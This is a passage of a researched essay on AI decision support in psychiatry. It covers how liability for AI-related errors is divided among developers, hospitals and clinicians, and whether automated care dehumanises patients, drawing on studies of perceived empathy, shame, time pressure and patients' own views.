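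This standard applies in the same way to both deaths. The psychiatrist who skipped her questions fails it because she didn't check the low score against the patient. The psychiatrist who talked to the man with the high score and recorded why she disagreed meets it, even though he died. The proposal doesn't specify how much checking is enough in a fifteen-minute appointment, so a court would still have to decide.

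Under layered accountability, each party is responsible for the risks it could control and prevent. Developers are responsible for design, testing and misleading claims; hospitals for choosing the tool, testing it on their own patients, training staff and responding to alerts; and clinicians for how they apply the output to a particular patient. If a hospital forces staff to use an opaque suicide-risk tool that it has never tested locally, Madeira and colleagues would attribute the main failure to the hospital rather than the psychiatrist.

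If clinicians could escape liability by relying on certified software, they would have less reason to question it. If clinicians carried all the liability, developers and hospitals would have less reason to fix their own mistakes. A no-fault fund would compensate families without a long dispute over blame, but it might leave developers with too little incentive to prevent harm.

State laws divide responsibility differently. Illinois permits AI support only if the clinician keeps "full responsibility" for its outputs. In Rhode Island, clinicians are responsible for their clinical judgement and for reasonable oversight, but not for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". The Rhode Island rule is fairer, because a therapist can check a draft note but can't inspect the model that produced it.

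Holding several parties accountable could still leave a family worse off if the developer blames the hospital, the hospital blames the psychiatrist, and the family has to work out who was responsible for what. One remedy, which many legal systems already use, is to let the family recover full damages from any party that shares liability and leave the parties to divide the cost afterwards.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

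Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control, but the developer of a learning system may be unable to predict its behaviour, and its user may understand it even less. If a suicide-risk model gives a man a low score for reasons nobody can reconstruct, it may seem that nobody is to blame for any harm that follows.

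One reply is that people can foresee the kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one. A hospital that buys a model to predict suicide risk doesn't know which patients the model will miss, but it can learn that the model will miss many and require staff to question patients with low scores. Daniel Tigard also argued in 2021 that holding someone responsible involves more than blame. A hospital can owe a family an explanation and a change in its procedures even if no one deserves punishment. Some deaths will still be nobody's fault, as some were before AI.

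Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots received much of the blame, although automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

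A psychiatrist could be in the same position if her hospital makes her use a score that she can't examine, gives her no time to check it and then blames her because she signed the decision. But she usually has more control than this comparison suggests, because she can talk to the patient. If every clinician could blame the software, patients would lose a protection they need. An employer or insurer often pays the damages, though that doesn't spare her a disciplinary hearing or the knowledge that her patient died.

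California's AB 2575 would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override an AI output was a superseding cause, a later event that frees the earlier party from liability, as CalMatters explains. It would also have banned retaliation against staff for overriding AI or relying on it. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, the California Hospital Association said that clinicians whose overrides harmed patients would escape consequences. The bill's text partly addressed this objection by keeping clinicians' duty to meet the standard of care.

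Newsom vetoed AB 2575 too. According to Holland & Knight's account of the veto message, he considered the bill's "solely based on" test impractical and thought the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both objections seem to concern the ban on retaliation, not the liability rule. An earlier law, AB 316, already bars developers from escaping liability by claiming that their AI acted autonomously, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025). Developers can still argue that the psychiatrist should have overridden the AI.

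## Whether automated care dehumanises patients

Some people object to automated care even when it works well. If a program correctly rates a woman's suicide risk as low, picks an antidepressant that suits her and books her next appointment, she may still feel that the clinic has processed her like a form. This complaint is usually called dehumanisation, which means treating or perceiving a person as lacking human qualities such as feeling, agency or individuality.

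### Likening people to animals or machines

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam describes two forms of dehumanisation. One denies people qualities that seem to separate humans from other animals, such as self-control, reasoning and a moral sense, and so likens them to animals. The other denies them qualities that seem central to being human whether or not animals share them, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own, and so likens them to machines or objects. In three studies, Haslam and colleagues asked participants to rate personality traits on each kind of humanness. The two ratings were either unrelated or negatively related, which suggests that people have two distinct ideas of humanness.

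A nurse who says that a man with psychosis "only understands force" is likening him to an animal. A psychiatrist who adjusts his dose without asking how he feels is treating him like a machine. Haslam expects disgust or contempt to accompany the animal form of dehumanisation and indifference to accompany the mechanical form, which he links to medicine and technology. The same patient can suffer both. Critics of automated care mostly accuse it of the mechanical form, but a high score for violence could also make staff more likely to see a patient as a creature without self-control.

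People can dehumanise others without hostility. In Haslam's research, for example, undergraduates saw themselves as having more of the warm, emotional side of human nature than the average student. Software can contribute to dehumanisation without holding an opinion of anyone, either by changing how staff see a patient or by letting a clinic run a service in which nobody considers what the patient feels or wants.

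Impersonal care, objectification and loss of dignity are easy to confuse with dehumanisation. Care is impersonal when it doesn't depend on a relationship between particular people. A text message about an appointment is impersonal, but it doesn't imply that the recipient has no feelings. Objectification means treating someone as a thing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Haslam cites, listed seven ways of doing this: using people as tools, owning them, denying their autonomy, seeing them as inert, as interchangeable or as open to violation, and ignoring their feelings. Objectification overlaps heavily with the mechanical form of dehumanisation. A patient loses dignity when a gown leaves him half naked, because he can feel shame, but the nurse who hands it to him may sympathise completely.

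### How medicine produces it

Haque and Waytz (2012), in *Dehumanization in Medicine*, define dehumanisation as denying someone a distinctively human mind, which includes the capacity to feel and the capacity to plan and choose. They blame hospital routines more than cruel staff. Three of the six causes they describe have little or no clinical use: uniforms and routines that make everyone anonymous, staff's focus on what ill people can't do, and the perceived difference between doctor and patient. Calling someone "a schizophrenic" widens that difference because it defines the person by the illness.

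The other three causes of dehumanisation can help doctors work: thinking of bodies as mechanisms, dampening empathy, and distancing themselves morally from the pain that treatment inflicts. Haque and Waytz think a psychiatrist may need to dampen empathy in an acute crisis and heighten it in long-term therapy. If they are right, the aim can't be to remove all mechanical thinking from psychiatry, because psychiatrists need some of it to work out whether a patient's restlessness comes from anxiety or from a drug.

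They also argue that technology increases the distance between doctor and patient, since an image or a graph is easier to treat coldly than a face. Including personal information about the patient may be a simple way to reduce this distance. In one study they describe, radiologists who saw a photograph of the patient's face with each scan diagnosed more accurately and wrote longer reports. A suicide-risk alert could likewise include a sentence about the patient's work and family, so that the psychiatrist's first impression isn't based only on a percentage. The effect may be smaller in psychiatry, however, because radiologists, unlike psychiatrists, rarely meet their patients.

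### Empathy that AI cannot have

In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues suggested that a computer might one day treat several hundred psychiatric patients an hour. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was appalled. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not take over work that depends on respect, understanding and love, even if they became able to do it.

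Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, develop this into an argument about medicine:

1. Good care of people who are ill, grieving or afraid requires empathy.
2. Empathy involves resonating with another person's emotions and wanting to help, as well as recognising what they feel.
3. AI can at most recognise and represent feelings.
4. AI therefore can't provide this part of care, and a system that appears to provide it misleads the patient.

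They argue that care requires empathy, citing research that links empathy to three benefits. Patients tell more of their history to clinicians who seem attuned to them, they follow treatment better when they trust that the clinician is worried about them, and people with cancer cope better after an empathic conversation about the diagnosis. The first two matter a great deal in psychiatry, where the patient's history provides most of the evidence and many patients stop taking their medication.

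But all this research concerns patients who felt that their clinician empathised. Montemayor and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on the patient's feeling, and that the clinician needn't have any special inner sensation. A program that produced the same feeling might therefore produce the same benefits. They reply that a program could do so only by deceiving people. They would not expect the same benefits in patients who know they are talking to software, though they concede that this needs testing. They also fear that health systems short of money will use the phrase "empathic AI" to lower people's expectations of human care.

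Another reply rejects their definition of empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. A psychiatrist seeing the twelfth patient of the day may do no more than that. This reply works for some tasks but not others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes uses in which a patient only needs help from those in which the patient needs to feel truly cared for, such as therapy and the treatment of long-term illness, which makes up much of psychiatry.

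### Empathic replies and the AI label

AI replies score well for empathy when people don't know who wrote them. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum and asked health professionals to rate a doctor's answer and ChatGPT's answer to each. The raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing short replies on a forum, so the study didn't test how they treat their own patients. *In praise of empathic AI* adds that the raters were onlookers rather than the people who had asked for help.

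People value replies less when they believe AI wrote them. In experiments by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024), AI's messages made recipients feel more heard than messages from other people did, but recipients felt less heard if they believed a message came from AI. In nine experiments by Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), 6,282 participants read AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a person or AI, and they rated those with the human label as more empathic and supportive. The gap was mainly due to replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than understanding alone.

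Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), however, reported that people judged AI's responses more compassionate than human ones even when they knew who had written each. This is compatible with the result from Rubin and colleagues, who isolated the label's effect by keeping the text the same and changing the label. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and AI's may have been good enough to outweigh the label's effect.

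For decision support, the more relevant case is a doctor who uses AI. In two experiments with 2,280 people, Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) presented identical medical advice as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor working with AI. Participants trusted the advice less and found it less empathic when AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, as *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology* also reports. However, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (August 2026) reports that some experiments on AI-supported doctors found no loss of trust, while others found that the doctors seemed less competent or empathic. A psychiatrist who tells patients about her software may therefore lose a little of their trust, but that doesn't justify hiding it.

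These studies measure perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reply seems to its reader. Being cared for also depends on whether somebody is concerned about the patient and will act on that concern. A gruff psychiatrist may say little to a suicidal man, ring four hospitals to find him a bed and call the next morning to ask how he slept. He would rate her poorly on empathy, but she has cared for him. A chatbot might send the same man a beautiful message without anyone knowing he had written.

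People may value a kind message less when it is labelled as coming from software partly because they learn that nobody took the trouble to write it, which is a reasonable response. Prejudice against machines may also contribute, and the experiments can't separate the two. They also used imagined patients or brief online exchanges, so they don't show how a label affects someone who has relied on the same clinic for years.

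### What is unique about a patient

Critics who say that a risk score turns a person into a number believe that respecting patients as individuals means attending to what distinguishes them. A score depends only on the patient's record, so everyone with the same recorded features gets the same score. A clinic that relies on it therefore treats those patients as interchangeable, which Nussbaum counts as a form of objectification. *Lost in digitalization* (November 2026) uses the term "Personality Neglect Bias" for a related fault, the systematic disregard of a patient's psychological makeup and preferences. This bias can harm an individual without discriminating against any group, so an audit that compares error rates by race or sex would miss it.

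Many people expect AI to overlook what is distinctive about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this expectation "uniqueness neglect". In one experiment, they offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would perform it, compared with about 26% when a computer would, although both had the same record of accuracy. In later experiments, resistance to AI was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, and when AI only supported a human's decision.

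These experiments show what people believe about AI, not whether AI neglects what is unique about them. Psychiatrists generalise as well. More than half of the usual-care patients in the PETRUSHKA trial received the same drug, sertraline. A program that takes account of age, past treatment and feared side effects may distinguish between patients better than a doctor who prescribes the same drug to most of them. But a psychiatrist can ask unplanned questions about things that a score leaves out because nobody thought to collect them. If a patient mentions that she sings in a choir, for example, the psychiatrist can ask whether a drug that dries the mouth would bother her.

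People also weigh their dislike of AI against other considerations. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) clarified in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that their finding holds when all else is equal. In a US survey experiment, *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. The odds of choosing AI rose by about half when respondents read that it was more accurate than specialists, and by about a quarter when the clinic promised that its staff would listen carefully to the patient's preferences, values and goals in a 45-minute interview.

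### A judgement nobody answers for

Suppose the woman with the low risk score thinks the score is wrong. If a psychiatrist had made the same judgement, she could ask for the reasons, say what they left out and hold the psychiatrist to account if things went badly. On one view, anyone who judges another person's mind or likely conduct owes that person this kind of answer. Software can't give it, because it takes no responsibility and has nothing to lose. On this view, letting software judge her therefore means managing her as an object, even though she is a person with a right to reply.

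*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that patients can justifiably expect recognition in a clinical encounter, in Hegel's sense of two people each acknowledging the other as a person, and that honesty and respect for autonomy depend on it. *Why care resists coding* (2026) adds that a simulation can copy the surface of empathy without the sensitivity to vulnerability and accountability that caring for someone demands.

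Patients can't question a blood test either, yet few feel disrespected by one. A doctor interprets the result, orders another test if the patient doubts it, and takes responsibility for what follows. If a psychiatrist does the same with a risk score, the patient has someone to answer her. LLMs complicate the comparison, because a chatbot can offer reasons and change its answer when she objects. But those reasons may not be what produced its first answer, and it can't regret a mistake or lose a licence over one.

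The reply works only if somebody does answer. It fails when a doctor says that the computer made the decision, or when a patient's protest about her score is treated as further grounds for disbelieving her, which can be a testimonial injustice. It would also fail in a late stage of the Utah pilot if the physician named on a renewal knew nothing about the patient. Institutions can fail in the same way without software, as when a committee refuses treatment by form letter and leaves the patient with nobody to argue with.

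### Where the saved time goes

The cardiologist Eric Topol argued in *Deep Medicine* (2019) that AI could take over much of doctors' routine work and let them spend that time with patients. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), he still hopes that freeing doctors from their screens will let them be present again during visits and help restore empathy and trust.

Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, doubt that AI will give patients more time with clinicians. Even if AI saves time, managers decide how to use it. Private clinics earn more by treating more patients, while public ones have to manage budgets and waiting lists. Managers can also count minutes per patient easily, whereas care is hard to measure. Sparrow and Hatherley conclude that most of the saved time will go to seeing more patients. HealthExec reports a similar prediction from Nagy and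 Sisk.

AI may not save doctors much time. Sparrow and Hatherley point out that electronic records made data easier to store, and hospitals responded by demanding more of it. Doctors also have to check what the software produces. And when software collects a history automatically, doctor and patient lose a chance for an unplanned turn in the conversation to bring up something important.

Topol recognised in 2019 that employers might use the extra efficiency from AI to "squeeze clinicians more", and called on doctors to resist. Sparrow and Hatherley call such resistance a hope rather than a prediction. They expect AI to weaken doctors by making some of their skills redundant, shifting authority to the people who run the computers and monitoring doctors' performance. They also note that doctors failed to stop the spread of bad electronic records.

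Suppose a psychiatrist has sixteen 15-minute appointments in four hours and spends 5 minutes of each on notes. An AI scribe that cuts the notes to 1 minute saves 64 minutes in total. The clinic could use that time to give every patient 14 minutes of conversation instead of 10, or it could shorten appointments to 11 minutes and see 21 patients, still with 10 minutes of conversation each.

In the second clinic, each patient gets as much time as before, and five more people get an appointment. Sparrow and Hatherley themselves say that public services may choose this to make access fairer. For someone with severe depression who faces a six-month wait, it may be the more humane choice. The argument therefore shows that AI may fail to make care more personal, but not that it makes care less personal. One danger is that clinics will also cut the time each patient gets. In the PreA trial, consultations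 were shorter when a chatbot had interviewed the patient first. Another danger is that a psychiatrist who sees 21 people in a morning will find it harder to remember them as individuals.

Clinics might protect conversation better if they measured it. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, says that relationships, communication and clinical judgement are the key elements of care and that health systems usually measure none of them. He thinks AI could measure them. Managers could then consider these measures alongside the number of appointments, although staff who know that software is scoring their warmth may start acting warmly for the sake of the score.

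### When people dehumanise patients

All four arguments compare automated care with a good clinician who has time, but many psychiatric patients have not had that kind of care. Staff restrain some patients and medicate others by force, and compulsory care can leave people feeling like animals even when the law permits it. Haslam cites the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who accused psychiatry of treating people as defective machines long before hospitals had AI. Haque and Waytz describe an experiment on the effects of power. Compared with participants who imagined being a junior surgeon or a nurse, those who imagined being the senior surgeon chose a more painful treatment and described the patient as colder and shallower. The experiment is relevant to psychiatry because a psychiatrist who can detain people has more power than most surgeons.

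Rushed visits also do harm, though it is less obvious. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, many of the heart patients interviewed felt that doctors were short of time and too attached to guidelines. One half-joked that if care got any worse, an hour with a computer would be better than seeing a doctor. But these patients expected AI to make the problem worse. Shame and Medicine, a research project at Exeter, describes an article by the sociologist Allison Pugh about a virtual nurse that prepared low-income patients in Boston to leave hospital. Human staff spent seven minutes on this on average, while patients who struggled to read needed closer to an hour, which software can easily provide.

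Care in Uncertainty's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* argues that AI seems more empathic than doctors because health systems stop doctors from behaving like human beings. If so, the remedy is to lengthen consultations and reduce paperwork, partly with AI. The argument is persuasive about rushed visits but less so about coercion and stigma, which persist even when staff have time.

The psychologist Robert Levenson, discussing harm in AI and human therapy in the American Academy's collection, argues that the failings of human care make a fair comparison between the two necessary. Those failings don't show that software would treat patients better. On a ward that uses a program to predict violence, staff still decide whether to strap a patient down, and the program's score may make them quicker to do it.

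### Sparing patients shame

Impersonality can also be a benefit. Shame stops some patients from seeking care or telling the doctor something important. Palmer and Schwan (2021) argue in *Beneficent dehumanization* that using AI in place of a human may remove this obstacle, because the shame often comes from facing another person. They conclude that this is sometimes permissible and even desirable, because dehumanisation in medicine isn't always wrong and can protect other medical values.

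The teacher with depression had stopped an earlier antidepressant that ended his sex life, and told nobody. He might have disclosed this in a questionnaire. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, two participants likewise saw an advantage in AI that would not judge them, and one said they kept things from human doctors to avoid judgement. Other people may want a doctor most when the subject is frightening. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, an experiment on stigmatised illness, allows that someone truly at risk of AIDS may hide risky behaviour from a person, or may care more about survival than privacy and want an authoritative human physician.

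Palmer and Schwan's case is strong, but "dehumanisation" seems the wrong word for it. Although the exchange is impersonal, a clinic that lets the teacher type his answer has noticed that he feels shame and has tried to spare him, which is the opposite of treating him as a thing without feelings.

Some shame lifts only when another person hears the secret and doesn't recoil. A new mother with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) may have unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby and believe they make her a monster. Typing these thoughts into a form may help her disclose them, but she may also need a psychiatrist to look at her and say that they are a familiar symptom.

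### What psychiatric patients say

For *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 US adults who said they had OCD. Several described the kind of comfort the new mother might need. One found it very reassuring during a flare to hear from an experienced therapist that the thoughts weren't a sign of insanity. The same participant valued a therapist who had disclosed having obsessive thoughts too. Software could imitate that disclosure only by lying. Another participant called replacing human interaction with AI "really icky".

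The interviews also included a concrete version of the uniqueness argument. One participant had suffered rare side effects from every drug they had taken, and wanted a human who knew this to adjust the dose, not a computer "going off of a formula". A program could store that history, but the participant seems to worry that its advice would not take the history into account.

Few participants wanted AI kept out altogether. One was happy for a therapist to look things up with AI but would dislike getting answers from it directly. Another thought it could do the initial analysis before a doctor took over. A third didn't much like the idea of an AI therapist but would welcome phone software that learned their habits and warned them when they were becoming manic.

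The appeal of reassurance calls for caution in people with OCD, because seeking it repeatedly is part of the illness and can prolong it. A chatbot that reassures someone forty times a night may feel kinder than a therapist who declines to, but it may do more harm. The interviews took place in 2024 and were mainly about digital technology, with only one planned question on AI. Half the participants were under about 26, and the researchers recruited many through online OCD groups. The interviews show what some patients care about, but not how common each view is.

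Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions and insights*, surveyed patients who had used an AI system while on a psychiatric waiting list in Kingston, Canada. The patients wrote about their problems and answered questionnaires. The software estimated how severe their symptoms were and how urgently they should see a psychiatrist, and suggested a type of online therapy from options that differed in how much human contact they involved. A psychiatrist confirmed every recommendation. Of 101 patients, 45 filled in the optional survey.

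Many patients liked the system because it got them care. One had been unable to reach a psychiatrist through a family doctor, and another reported getting the right help and medication "after 37 years". Some objected that people are too complicated for AI, or that it would miss a gut feeling. One would accept it for intake but not for diagnosis or treatment. Another wrote that the AI had diagnosed depression when the real problem was ADHD. The software didn't make diagnoses, so either the clinic had explained it badly or the patient had reasonably taken a recommended pathway for a diagnosis.

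Most complaints about the lack of human contact concerned the online therapy that followed. Patients who had weekly phone calls said the calls kept them going, and one said they would certainly have given up without them. Another patient, however, liked writing without a professional watching, which supports Palmer and Schwan. More than half the patients dropped out, which the researchers attribute partly to technical faults and the lack of live contact.

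These results probably make the system look better than it is. Patients with strong views were more likely to answer, some of the researchers had helped develop the software, and no comparison group went through ordinary triage. Knyahnytskyi and colleagues also don't report how many people held each view. The survey still shows why waiting lists matter to this debate, since a patient who has waited years may find being sorted by a program less dehumanising than being ignored.

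### Supporting a clinician or replacing one

The empathy argument is a weak objection to showing a psychiatrist a ranked list on a screen, and Montemayor and colleagues exclude diagnostics and data gathering from it. The list's lack of empathy doesn't matter as long as the psychiatrist cares about the patient. The argument applies when software, rather than a psychiatrist, responds to someone who is frightened or grieving.

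Uniqueness and answerability depend on how the psychiatrist uses the output. If she asks about the choir and is free to prescribe the second drug on the list, the patient is heard as an individual and has someone to answer to them. If the crisis team turns away everyone with a low score, software has replaced the clinician's judgement, even though a clinician is still present. Only the argument about saved time applies to every tool, including a scribe that makes no recommendations.

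Services can also replace a clinician one task at a time. An intake assistant might take the history, a program might rank the drugs and a chatbot might renew the prescription, and each step could be safe and convenient. Sparrow and Hatherley's point about lost conversations matters most here, because the steps together might remove the patient's relationship with the clinician even though no single step does. A stable patient loses little when a chatbot renews her sertraline, as long as someone who knows her still asks twice a year how she is and has time to listen.
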